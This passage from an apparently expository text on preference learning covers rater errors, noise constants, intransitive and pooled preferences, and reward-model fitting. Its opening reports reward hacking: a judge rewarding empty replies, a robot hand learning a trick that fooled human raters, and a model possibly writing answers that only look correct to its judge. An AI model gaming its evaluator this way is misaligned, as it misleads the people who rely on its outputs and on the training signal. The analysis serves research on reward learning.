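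Yet every collapse in *Random Is Hard to Beat* happened with fresh labels. The judge compared the current model's own responses throughout training but still rewarded empty and irrelevant ones. Switching to Skywork or GPT-5-mini under the same procedure removed the large losses of accuracy. The fault therefore lay in the judge, and new queries gave it more opportunities to repeat the error. Human raters would have been a safeguard against this failure, because they would have rejected an empty reply to a reasonable question. But they did not stop the robot hand from learning its trick, even though that system asks for human choices throughout training.

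Adaptive selection doesn't change this. It can show the rater a suspicious output sooner, but if the rater misjudges it, the program becomes more confident in the wrong utility. If the reward networks in an ensemble have all learned from the same mistaken choices, they will also agree with each other, so the program will stop querying the rater about that output.

The better results with GPT-5-mini also call for some caution, because GPT-5-mini both labelled the training pairs and scored the final win rates. Stable benchmark accuracy rules out a general collapse, but the model could still have learned to write answers that only look correct to GPT-5-mini.

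## Random error in real answers

The faulty judges in the last section made the same kind of mistake repeatedly, but a person can also make mistakes at random. Alice may have a stable idea of her street and still sometimes click the wrong image because her attention slipped or the two images were hard to tell apart. Such errors always lengthen a search. They can also make it end in the wrong place, depending on the program's assumptions about them.

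### What an error costs

Suppose the rater has the same probability p of answering wrongly for every pair. Each answer then provides at most 1 − h(p) bits about the target, by the formula for information gain. The last column of the table applies this limit to the earlier example of locating a target to within about 3 per cent on each of four features.

| Wrong answers | Most information per answer | Queries needed, relative to no errors | Minimum for four features |
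|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 bit | 1 | about 12 |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 1.9 | about 22 |
| 25% | 0.19 bits | 5.3 | about 62 |
| 30% | 0.12 bits | 8.4 | about 99 |

The number of queries needed rises faster as the error rate grows. Going from no errors to 10 per cent adds about 10 queries, while going from 25 to 30 per cent adds about 37. When the rater's accuracy is close to 50 per cent, the information from each answer falls with the square of the rater's advantage over chance, so a rater who is right 55 per cent of the time must answer about four times as many queries as one who is right 60 per cent of the time.

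### A wrong noise constant

If the program models the errors correctly, they slow the search but don't bias it. When Alice errs a quarter of the time, the model's prediction under the true target is three right answers for each wrong one, and her actual answers roughly match that. Under any other target, the predicted split is different on some queries, so as answers accumulate, the true target fits them best.

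Suppose Alice errs 25 per cent of the time but the program assumes 1 per cent. In the logistic model, its noise constant k is then about four times too high. If the program asks about the same boundary three times, there is a 16 per cent chance that most of her answers are wrong, which would leave it at least 99 per cent sure of the wrong side. With the correct error rate, two answers against one would make it only 75 per cent sure, and it would be right in three out of four such cases.

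Setting k too low wastes queries instead. If a rater is right 90 per cent of the time and the program assumes 75 per cent, its k is half the true value. Two matching answers about a boundary should raise the program's confidence to almost 99 per cent, but with this k it will need four.

A wrong k can also move the estimate. A rater with a target of 0.3 and a true k of 10 prefers 0.4 to 0.6 about 69 per cent of the time. Given many answers to this one query, a program that assumes k = 20 will estimate the target as 0.4, while one that assumes k = 5 will estimate it as 0.1. Adaptive queries reduce this bias because the program keeps moving the midpoint between the two options towards its current estimate, and a rater whose target is at the midpoint chooses each option half the time whatever k is. But if the assumed k is much too high, the posterior may become so narrow before the estimate reaches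 the target that new answers barely move it.

### Why adaptive searches are exposed

Fayazbakhsh, Ataee and Fazli (2025) point out in *Cold-Start Active Preference Learning in Socio-Economic Domains* that a wrong answer harms an adaptive method twice, because it distorts the model and the distorted model then chooses the later queries.

The brightness example shows how long the second effect lasts. Suppose the sky Alice remembers has a brightness of 80, and in the first query, which divides the scale at 50, she picks the darker image by mistake. The program is correctly set to an error rate of 10 per cent, so it gives the upper half a probability of 10 per cent and places the next boundary at 28, well away from the target. She correctly picks the brighter image. Each such answer multiplies the probability of the upper half by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, so it rises to 18, then 32, then 58 per cent.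 Undoing the slip takes three correct answers in a row, and would take six if the program had assumed an error rate of 1 per cent. With random pairs, the slip would still have damaged the estimate, but it would not have affected the choice of later queries.

Adaptive queries are also harder to answer. With k = 10 and a target that could be anywhere from 0 to 1, a rater comparing 0.4 with 0.6 picks the worse output 28 per cent of the time on average. Once the search has narrowed the target to between 0.4 and 0.6, the average error on the same pair rises to 45 per cent, and the information in an answer drops from 0.19 bits to 0.01. A program that measured a rater's error rate on random pairs and treated it as fixed would therefore give the late answers far too much weight. The logistic model accounts for this change if its k is right.

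The start of a search is also risky, because the program has little basis for choosing queries. Fayazbakhsh and colleagues cite benchmarks in which random selection beat well-known active strategies when labels were few. Their own method ranks the items along the direction in which the data vary most and trains on that ranking before asking any queries. With a simulated rater that made errors, it did better than active strategies that started without any training. It was designed for measures such as socio-economic status, where many indicators rise and fall together. The main direction of variation among pictures of streets, however, is unlikely to help much in finding the one Alice remembers.

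### Fresh and persistent errors

Asking a rater the same question again helps correct a random error only if the rater is no more likely to repeat the error than to make it the first time. In that case, with an error rate of 25 per cent, a majority vote is wrong 16 per cent of the time over three answers and 10 per cent of the time over five. Jamieson and Nowak prove how many votes per question are enough to rank a set of items. By their formula, for at least a 95 per cent chance of ranking 100 items with no mistakes, 32 votes per question are enough when the error rate is 10 per cent, and 82 when it is 25 per cent. The formula is cautious, so fewer would probably be enough.

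Asking different questions is a better use of a rater's time than repeating one, even if the rater's errors are independent each time. At an error rate of 25 per cent, three answers to the same question carry at most 0.45 bits, or 0.37 if the program keeps only the majority answer and discards the margin. Three different, well-chosen questions could carry up to 0.57 bits. A program that maintains a posterior already averages out errors across different questions, so it seldom needs to repeat one.

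Repeating a question doesn't correct a persistent error. Alice may remember what she answered, or a distorted window in one image may put her off every time she sees it. Asking her 82 times would then yield the same wrong answer 82 times. Jamieson and Nowak consider persistent errors the natural assumption for a single human rater. They show that, under this assumption, no method can tell apart two possible rankings that differ in just one comparison with a probability greater than 1 − p.

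They get around this by collecting indirect votes. To decide between items i and j, the algorithm picks other items that may rank between them, called voters, and has the rater compare each one with both i and j. If the rater prefers i to a voter and that voter to j, that counts as a vote for i. The method fails for close neighbours, which have few items between them, so the algorithm skips an item when it cannot find enough voters. The guarantee is therefore weak. With 100 items and 15 voters per decision, it covers only three items.

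In practice the method did much better than that. On the 100 audio signals, where no question could be repeated, its rankings using the two-dimensional map disagreed with people's judgements on 31 per cent of pairs, while the map itself disagreed on 23 per cent.

With an image generator, the program can also ask indirectly by creating two new images with the same halfway plane as the old pair, so that the rater answers the same question without recognising it. This helps if the error came from a flaw in one picture, but not if the rater's screen makes every sky look too dark.

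More data does not remove persistent errors either. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, most of them labelled by language models, to train the reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the small starting set did not improve the results, whereas adding checked pairs kept improving them. If the errors had been independent, they should have at least partly averaged out over so many pairs, although the new pairs may also have added little new information.

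### How consistent people are

Repeating a question can reveal a rater's error rate even if nobody knows the right answer. If each answer is independently wrong with probability p, two answers to the same query match with probability p² + (1 − p)². Error rates of 10, 25 and 30 per cent therefore give match rates of 82, 62.5 and 58 per cent. The method needs many repeats, because 20 repeated queries would produce about 16 matches at a 10 per cent error rate and 12 or 13 at 25 per cent, a difference that chance could easily hide. It also misses persistent errors, because a rater who repeats a mistake gives matching answers.

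In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets used for aligning language models. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies from 0 to 100, and in PluriHarms they scored how harmful a prompt was. The researchers found cases where the same person had scored two nearly identical items, and counted a gap of 15 points or more between the two scores as inconsistent.

| Dataset | Pairs of similar items | Inconsistent pairs | Median person's share of inconsistent pairs |
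|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 20% | 56% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 36% | 37% |

The two PRISM figures presumably differ so much because a few consistent people contributed many of the pairs. The PluriHarms prompts were also less alike than the PRISM items, so some of the gaps may reflect real differences in meaning.

These are ratings rather than choices, and a person whose scores drift may still choose reliably between two items shown together. The closest figure to an error rate for choices comes from 392 cases in PluriHarms where the researchers judged one of two similar prompts to be clearly more harmful. In 7.9 per cent of these cases, the participant rated that prompt at least 15 points less harmful than the other. One participant gave 100 to a prompt about children tormenting a stray cat and 6 to a more graphic version that takes place over several days. The figure excludes smaller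 reversals, so the total rate was probably higher.

Liu and colleagues had several kinds of annotators relabel pairs of replies, then measured how often the new labels matched those that people had already checked with the help of search engines and language models.

| Who labelled the pairs | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
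| Language models and people together | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

If every mismatch on the subjective questions were a random error, a person's label would carry at most 0.20 bits, and a project would need about five times as many labels as it would with perfect ones. But the mismatches probably also include differences in taste, which more labels from the same people would not remove. The comparison also favours annotators with AI tools, because people with such tools made the reference labels. On objective questions, people without tools may have lacked the facts. The subjective questions are more informative because there are fewer facts to look up, and on those, people alone did about as well as people and language models together.

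### When there may be no preference to find

All of this assumes that people have stable preferences and make errors in reporting them. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that this is always true. They draw on research into what Philip Converse in 1964 called non-attitudes, answers people give to survey questions on which they have no opinion. People also construct preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so their answers change with the wording.

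To see which of these explained the inconsistencies in PRISM, the researchers took the 44 cases where one person had scored the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They classified each case by its content and pattern of scores. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes. In one of these, a person scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another 14 looked like constructed preferences. For example, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem balanced or evasive. In four cases the rater seemed to have misread the task, and only one case looked like a real but unsettled view.

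The researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent, so 25 out of 44 does not show that most answers are non-attitudes. They also classified the cases using their own judgement of which content could support a preference. An inattentive rater could just as easily have produced the scores for the greeting. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with content and wording, which makes inattention an incomplete explanation.

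For a logistic model, a pure non-attitude is fairly harmless. A person who has no preference between two greetings picks each about half the time, and the model correctly estimates that the greetings have equal utility. Constructed preferences are more harmful. In PluriHarms, people rated three pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words, and 16.7 per cent of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it. If a wording pushes many people in the same direction, more answers will only make the program's estimate of the wording's effect more precise.

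Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the more consistent half of the PluriHarms participants rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and that removing the least consistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. They conclude that the errors tend to make judgements more permissive. That may be right, but the scale itself could produce part of the pattern, because people who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent, while random answers spread over the whole scale average about 50. Discarding inconsistent raters therefore changes the result as well as reducing noise, and the researchers leave open whether it improves reward models.

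Alice is in a better position than someone rating greetings, because she remembers a particular street. Her preference between two streets is probably stable where her memory is clear. But if she never noticed the colour of the doors, a query about doors will make her construct a preference, and the program will treat that preference as part of the target.

### What the form of the question changes

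*Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026), written in 2022, tested six interfaces for collecting people's opinions: a single rating slider, a pair of options, several sliders and three kinds of ranking. Every interface had an "I don't know" option. The study had 360 participants after excluding people who answered implausibly fast or failed other checks. Each participant used one interface to guide a program that either summarised news articles or adjusted the colours of photographs.

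People needed more rounds with the single slider than with pairs, and rankings took longer per round than pairs. Ties gave the clearest evidence that an interface can create errors. People ranking summaries used "I don't know" about six times as often when they could not place two summaries at the same level. With photographs, the difference was too small to rule out chance. Without either option, people who used them would have had to report a preference they did not have.

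Ou and colleagues recommend a ranking that allows ties and lets people show how far apart the options are, but their evidence for it is mixed. With photographs, the utility that the program learned from people's answers was higher for this ranking than for pairs, and people felt they had given clearer feedback. With summaries, the learned utility was higher for pairs. Learned utility is also only the program's own estimate, and people were not significantly more satisfied with the ranking than with pairs in either task.

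The study did not isolate the effects of order or fatigue. A program can guard against order effects fairly easily by randomizing which image appears on the left, so that a rater's tendency to pick that side becomes random error that averages out. Fatigue is harder to deal with because it lowers k as the session goes on, while adaptive queries are becoming more difficult.

### How much the remedies help

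Estimating k separately for each rater addresses false confidence, but it takes many answers. Even if a program could test a rater on ideal pairs whose difference in utility it already knew, its estimate of k would still have a standard error of about 28 per cent after 30 answers, as many as a whole search with PrefGen took. A practical program could start with a value fitted to earlier raters and adjust it gradually. It could err on the low side, because the queries wasted by a low value are easier to make up for than a confident mistake caused by a high one.

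Allowing for random answers also helps. Christiano and colleagues assume a 10 per cent chance that an answer is random, which prevents any single answer from changing the odds between two explanations by a factor of more than 19.

Allowing ties reduced wrong answers in Bıyık and colleagues' simulations, and it also makes each answer somewhat more informative. In the earlier example with five possible targets and outputs at 0.4 and 0.6, a forced choice gives 0.18 bits of information. Adding an "About Equal" button with the threshold δ = 1 raises this to 0.22 bits.

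Asking raters how confident they are could help more. Suppose a rater errs on 10 per cent of easy queries and 40 per cent of hard ones, and half the queries are hard. If a program uses only the average error rate of 25 per cent, it can get at most 0.19 bits per answer. If the rater accurately reports which queries were hard, the average limit rises to 0.28 bits, nearly 50 per cent more. This gain depends on raters knowing when they are likely to be wrong, and they may feel sure about the persistent errors that do the most harm.

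The best measured benefit came from improving the conditions in which people answer. Liu and colleagues had the same annotators check three similar sets of pairs, then trained a reward model on each checked set. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two replies, the model's average benchmark score was 0.4 points higher than the starting model's. The gain was 1.1 points when they also saw notes on what a good reply should contain, and 3.2 points when they followed a full protocol with search engines and AI tools. Differences between the sets could account for up to 0.6 points, so the smallest gain may be chance, but the largest is not. Most of this data concerned questions with checkable answers. For Alice, the equivalent aid would be an old photograph of the street.

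## Intransitive choices and raters who disagree

An old photograph would help Alice make fewer mistakes, and extra queries would average out many of the rest. But some inconsistency would remain even if raters never made mistakes. One person's choices can be intransitive, meaning that they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The pooled choices of several people can also be intransitive, even if each person is consistent. No single utility can reproduce either pattern.

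### How a careful rater can choose in a circle

Suppose Alice judges images of her street by the position of the houses and considers the light only if the positions seem equally good. She notices a difference in position only when it is at least two points on a scale where higher is better.

| Image | Position of the houses | Light |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 1 |

A rater thinks A and B are equally good in position, so she picks A for its light. She picks B over C for the same reason. But C's position is obviously better than A's, so she picks C over A. She would give the same answers tomorrow, yet no utility function can fit them, because it would have to rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

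According to Raheja and Pochhi, human preferences form cycles because different attributes dominate different comparisons. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, cite Amos Tversky's 1969 paper on intransitive preferences for a similar explanation. Rajagopalan and colleagues' raters switched between judging the overall content and judging the position of details. This could produce such cycles if the pair on the screen determined which one they judged.

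A noise constant k that varies from pair to pair cannot explain a real cycle. A low k moves a choice probability towards one half but never past it, so the rater still chooses the output with the higher utility more often than not. But one answer per pair cannot establish a cycle. A rater with a clear order who errs a quarter of the time will give cyclic answers for 19 per cent of triples, and a rater who guesses will do so for 25 per cent. To distinguish a real cycle from chance, a program has to query all three pairs repeatedly.

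### What a fitted model recovers

Developers usually fit a Bradley-Terry model whether or not a single utility exists. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove what they get. Let p be the true probability that raters pick the first output of a pair, and q the probability that the model predicts. The distance between the two is the KL divergence

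p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is zero only if q equals p. With unlimited answers, the fitted model is the member of the Bradley-Terry family with the smallest average distance from the real choice probabilities. The average gives each pair a weight equal to its share of the queries. These shares make up the comparison distribution, which records how often raters see each pair, whatever they answer.

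If some set of utilities matches all the real probabilities, the distance can be zero for every pair, and the weights make no difference as long as the compared pairs link all the outputs. If no set of utilities matches, the model is misspecified. Reducing its error on one pair then increases its error on another, and the comparison distribution determines which pairs have the larger errors.

For example, suppose three groups of equal size rank three outputs as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each of these preferences therefore gets two thirds of the answers, although every rater is consistent. The table shows what a Bradley-Terry model predicts after many answers.

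| Share of queries on A–B, B–C and A–C | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 45%, 45% and 10% | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| 50%, 50% and none | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| True probability | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

If the program queries all pairs equally often, it gives the three outputs equal utilities. If it queries only A–B and B–C, it ranks A first and predicts that A beats C with probability 0.80, when the true probability is 0.33. The answers don't reveal this error, because the model fits all of them. If the program had queried only B–C and A–C, it would have ranked B first.

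An adaptive program can easily end up in the last of these situations. Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm skips any comparison whose result follows from earlier ones, so once A has beaten B and B has beaten C, it never queries A and C. Zhao and Jun's simpler rule favours pairs with small estimated log-odds. After a few answers it would keep returning to A–B and B–C, with log-odds of 0.69, and neglect A–C, with estimated log-odds of 1.39. Both methods save queries by assuming that preferences are transitive. When the model is misspecified, adaptive querying therefore changes both what the program learns and how fast.

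A program can correct for uneven queries by giving more weight to answers about pairs it showed less often. With the 45, 45 and 10 per cent split, it would count each answer about A–C 3.3 times and each other answer 0.74 times, and would again find three equal utilities. Weighting makes the estimate noisier, because it depends heavily on a few answers, and it cannot work for a pair that the program never shows. Heckel and colleagues' algorithm avoids the problem because it compares items with random opponents and assumes no utility, so it would correctly give A, B and C the same score.

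Collecting more answers does not eliminate the error that arises when a Bradley-Terry model cannot match the true choice probabilities. Pukdee and colleagues simulated comparisons among 16 items, once with probabilities that such a model could match and once with altered probabilities that it could not. They chose the alterations so that the closest Bradley-Terry model stayed the same. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the estimated utilities approached the same values in both cases. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points in the first case, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points in the second.

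Giving the reward model more features may not help either. A model whose features do not distinguish A from C has to give them the same utility. In the three-group example, its best prediction is 0.50 for every pair, and a model that does distinguish them has the same best prediction. Dong and colleagues prove that the avoidable loss of any reward model has two parts. One comes from distinctions that the features miss, and it shrinks as the features become richer. The other comes from preferences that no utility can fit, and it tends to grow because richer features reveal more cycles.

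### Why anonymous answers hide the groups

The three groups in the example are not visible to a program that receives one anonymous answer at a time. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) analyses the simplest case, a single pair on which answers split evenly. The split could have several causes, and only some kinds of further question can distinguish them.

| Cause of the even split | Two different raters disagree | One rater disagrees on a repeat | "No preference", if offered |
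|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater answers at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always pick A, half always pick B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, but everyone must choose | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The first column of figures is the same in every row, so more anonymous answers would never distinguish the causes. An uneven result is almost as ambiguous. If 70 per cent of answers favour A, for instance, up to 60 per cent of all answers could be coin flips by people with no preference, and the rest could come from people who prefer A.

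Each cause calls for a different response. A program should average out random answers, personalise its outputs for a divided population, and ask a different question of raters with no preference. Saravanan and colleagues prove that repeated questions to the same rater reveal how much lasting disagreement there is, that an option to abstain reveals how often people have no preference, and that a program needs both to tell all three causes apart. They confirmed this only on simulated data that matched their assumptions, including that a rater's repeated answers are independent. A real rater who remembers an earlier guess and repeats it would look like someone with a firm preference.

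With several options, pairwise answers can fail to reveal groups with different preferences, even when nobody makes errors. Suppose half of a population ranks three posters ABC and the other half CBA. Every pair splits evenly, as it would if half ranked them ACB and half BCA. A designer looking for a compromise should choose B in the first population, where it is everyone's second choice, and C in the second. But if each answer comes from a different person, the designer can't tell the two populations apart.

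A ranking of all three posters would distinguish the two populations. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that when raters differ, pairwise choices alone can't identify the types of rater, and rankings of three or more options are needed. In this example, two answers known to come from the same person would also be enough. In the first population, anyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, while in the second, anyone who prefers A to B prefers C to B. The groups are therefore hidden partly because developers discard the record of who gave each answer.

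### What pooled answers measure

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that when raters want different things and the program draws all pairs equally often, the fitted utilities rank the outputs by their Borda count. An output's Borda count is the average probability that it beats each of the others. The name comes from a voting rule that gives each candidate points for every rival ranked below it. In the three-group example, each output beats one rival two thirds of the time and the other one third of the time, so all three have the same Borda count.

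A Borda count reflects how many people prefer an output but says little about how strongly they prefer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from poorer families. Suppose the information lowers utility by one unit for 80 per cent of users and raises it by ten units for the other 20 per cent. Including it raises average utility by 1.2 units, but about 80 per cent of the raters' answers will favour leaving it out, so training will remove it.

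The alternatives an output is compared with also matter. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equal-sized groups and three responses.

| Response | Utility for group 1 | Utility for group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Y | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

Y narrowly beats X in a direct comparison, but X beats Z 57 per cent of the time and Y beats Z only 52 per cent. DPO ranks Y highest if Z makes up 2 per cent of the responses that the developers sample for comparison, but ranks X highest if Z makes up 4 per cent, even with unlimited answers and no change in anyone's opinion. The ranking again depends on the comparison distribution, and here developers might not even notice that their sampling has changed.

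Shirali and colleagues argue that a model serving everyone should maximise average utility instead, but they prove that no method can learn average utility from anonymous choices. For example, if 40 per cent of raters prefer A by 6 units and 60 per cent prefer B by 1.6 units, the logistic model predicts an even split. It predicts the same split when every rater is indifferent, although A is better by 1.4 units on average in the first case.

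The average also has a serious weakness as a goal, because it requires a common unit of utility and choices alone cannot distinguish strong preferences from careful answering. Shirali and colleagues' model gives every group the same noise level, so raters who answer consistently count for more.

Pooling also gives raters a reason to lie. Suppose a rater likes A best, then B, then C, and expects a close contest between A and B. By picking C over B, they lower B's Borda count and help A win. Siththaranjan and colleagues use results from voting theory to show that this incentive exists whenever developers combine answers in this way. The incentive matters little for paid raters with no stake in the result, but it could matter a lot for a public chatbot trained on its users' feedback.

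Repeated training can worsen the effects of disagreement. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that is trained repeatedly on its own outputs after first its owner and then the public filter them by Bradley-Terry choices. In the long run, only outputs that both parties like best survive. If there are none, the owner's preferences determine the range of outputs, and the public's preferences only decide which outputs within that range remain. The proof assumes fixed utilities and perfect training, so the result indicates a tendency rather than a forecast.

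### Evidence from people

Pooled human answers show preferences that no single utility fits well. Dong and colleagues fitted reward models to three real datasets covering jokes (Jester), kinds of sushi, and chatbot responses (MT-Bench). As they gave the models more features, the loss from missed distinctions fell and the loss from irreconcilable preferences rose. The total loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. This suggests that disagreement is common enough to affect real reward models, but it does not show that individuals make intransitive choices.

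Chawla and colleagues looked for groups in data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. They fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, each with its own utilities, to pooled human choices about 50 kinds of pedestrian. The best fit had three components. Choices in the largest, with 59 per cent of the comparisons, favoured children and pregnant women. Choices in another, with 26 per cent, put doctors, executives and other high-status people who were obeying the law ahead of children and pregnant women. The remaining 15 per cent followed a different pattern from the largest component.

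A single utility would hide this split, and the two larger components are plausible moral outlooks. But the percentages depend on assuming that each group's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model with some random answers. Pairwise data alone can't rule out other explanations, and Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent check on the components.

Shirali and colleagues used a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated utilities for the four possible answers in three political groups, then calculated how a pooled fit would rank the answers. With equal sampling, the Borda count put the third answer first, although every group ranked it second or third. Average utility put "not at all likely" first. A moderate change in how often each answer came up for comparison changed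 the Borda winner. This is realistic evidence that the choice of rule matters, but it is indirect because respondents each chose from a list and never compared two answers. Shirali and colleagues also selected this question from a larger set.

It is less clear whether individuals choose in circles, because a dataset that pools one answer per person can't show this. A test would have to show each person the same pairs more than once without letting them remember their answers. A cycle like Alice's, between position and light, is a plausible risk in image searches, but nobody knows how common it is.

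### Language models as raters

Cycles are much easier to study in language models because researchers can ask a model the same question hundreds of times. Chawla and colleagues asked seven open-weight models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, to compare every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks. The tasks were to choose the funnier joke, the person a car should sacrifice, the larger American city and the isotope with the longer half-life. The researchers varied the wording, showed each pair in both orders and gave the options random labels.

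Their test relies on a property called strong stochastic transitivity. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Every model that gives each item one utility and adds the same kind of independent noise to each has this property. The researchers measured how far the choices fell short of it and compared that shortfall with the one in choices simulated from a single noisy order.

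All seven models fell further short than the simulations did in all four tasks. This remained true when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time, so the way they presented the questions does not explain it. The typical extra shortfall ranged from 0.02 percentage points, for Qwen 3.6 on city populations, to 9 points, for OLMo 3 on the car dilemmas. In one clear cycle, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

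Chawla and colleagues propose that each model contains several consistent orderings and draws on different ones from answer to answer, so that its pooled answers resemble those of a divided population. Their mixture model usually predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and half-lives. This supports the idea but doesn't establish it. Choices can violate strong transitivity without forming a cycle. In Si's example, a person prefers A to B and B to C nine times in ten, but A to C only six times in ten, which a single ordering would explain if the noise constant varied between pairs. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise could produce the same patterns as several orderings.

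The mixture also found only one component in 9 of the 28 combinations of model and task, although the transitivity test had detected a departure from transitivity in all of them. For DeepSeek-R1 14B on the car dilemmas, it found the equivalent of 4.9 components, close to the maximum of five that the researchers allowed. When they tested the method on simulated data, it reliably recovered up to four components but did worse with five.

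The results on factual questions suggest that some of these cycles reflect confusion rather than competing values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the 19th largest American city, third of the 50 cities in two of its components and 41st in its largest component. Of the triples of cities that included Denver, 13.8 per cent violated strong transitivity, compared with 5.7 per cent of all triples.

When a developer uses a language model as the rater, both causes mean that the labels may not fit any reward and that the choice of pairs will affect the result. Chawla and colleagues cite earlier work in which automated judges ranked chatbots differently depending on which chatbot served as the baseline. Replacing human raters with a language model therefore removes differences between people but does not guarantee a consistent preference. The four tasks did not include comparisons of long responses,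 which such raters usually make, so the problem may be larger or smaller there.

### Separate models, mixtures and richer answers

Fitting a separate model for each rater avoids pooling. Alice's search already works this way, since nobody else's answers affect it. But each person then has to answer enough queries to fit their own model. At the minimum of 12 queries for four features, a thousand people would have to answer 12,000 queries in total, and a reward model for a chatbot needs far more than four features. A separate model also doesn't resolve cycles within one person's choices.

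Mixtures reduce the data needed from each person by letting similar people share a model. *PAL*, for example, represents different people with ideal points. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes extensions of DPO that alternate between estimating each rater's type and training a separate model for each type. Such a method has to learn how many types there are and which one each new user belongs to. It works best with several answers from each rater, because a single answer reveals little about the rater's type.

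Developers can get some of the benefit with less effort by changing what they record. Shirali and colleagues designed an approximate correction to DPO that needs only one extra label for each comparison, from the same person on another pair. For the case in which every type of user judges every pair, they also found a training objective that leads to the model with the highest average utility. But it uses only the comparisons on which all types agree, and they prove that no objective of this direct kind can use the rest and still lead to that model. In the three-group example, the groups never all agree on a pair, so this method would have no data to learn from. Using all the data would require separate reward models, which take extra training and storage.

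Rankings of three or more outputs reveal more about each rater, but take longer to collect. They also force a rater's answers into a consistent order, so if Alice ranked her three images, the ranking would hide her cycle without explaining it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues try to detect disagreement without identifying the groups. Their reward model estimates a range of possible utilities for each output instead of a single number. In a test where some raters were told to prefer helpful responses and others to prefer harmless ones, the model assigned wide ranges where the two goals conflicted. Penalising wide ranges made the reward model much less likely to favour responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. However, with anonymous answers it is impossible to tell whether a wide range comes from disagreement or from noise, so the method is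 better suited to flagging possible disagreement than to describing what each group wants.

### Preferences without a utility

A general preference model takes two outputs and directly predicts the probability that raters prefer one to the other. It can represent cyclic preferences because it doesn't assign each output a utility score. Without a score to maximise, developers need another definition of the best result. Raheja and Pochhi describe one from game theory, the Nash solution, which is a model whose outputs are preferred to those of any other model at least half the time.

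In the three-group example, the Nash solution produces A, B and C equally often. Against an opponent that always produces A, it wins two thirds of the time with C, one third with B and half with A, which averages to one half. Any model that always gave the same output would lose two thirds of the time to one of the other two outputs. By contrast, training with a reward model that has three equal utilities changes nothing, so a model that starts out producing A 80 per cent of the time will continue to do so.

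The Nash solution depends only on the true choice probabilities, not on how often raters see each pair. This is its main advantage for adaptive querying, because a program can choose pairs freely without changing the goal, as long as it estimates the probabilities for all of them accurately. But the solution does not account for how much people care. If one output beats every other 51 per cent of the time, the Nash solution produces it every time, so the chatbot in the earlier example would still leave out the Pell Grant. When the preferences form a cycle, each user gets an output drawn at random, and a third of users will receive their last choice.

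A model that doesn't assign each output a utility also needs much more data. With 100 outputs, a Bradley-Terry model has to estimate 99 differences in utility, while a general model without further assumptions has to estimate 4,950 probabilities, one for each pair. The general model can't infer that A beats C from A beating B and B beating C, which is the inference that makes adaptive ranking so efficient. A neural network can generalise from similar pairs, but its predictions may be wrong for pairs unlike any that raters have judged.

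Training can exploit those errors just as it exploits errors in a reward model. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) use this tendency to find errors before they do harm. They train two language models against each other. One writes a response, and the other sees it and writes an alternative designed to make an ensemble of preference models disagree. Raters could then label these pairs. In small experiments with simulated preferences, this search produced more pairs on which the ensemble's average prediction was wrong, but it cannot find errors that all the preference models share.
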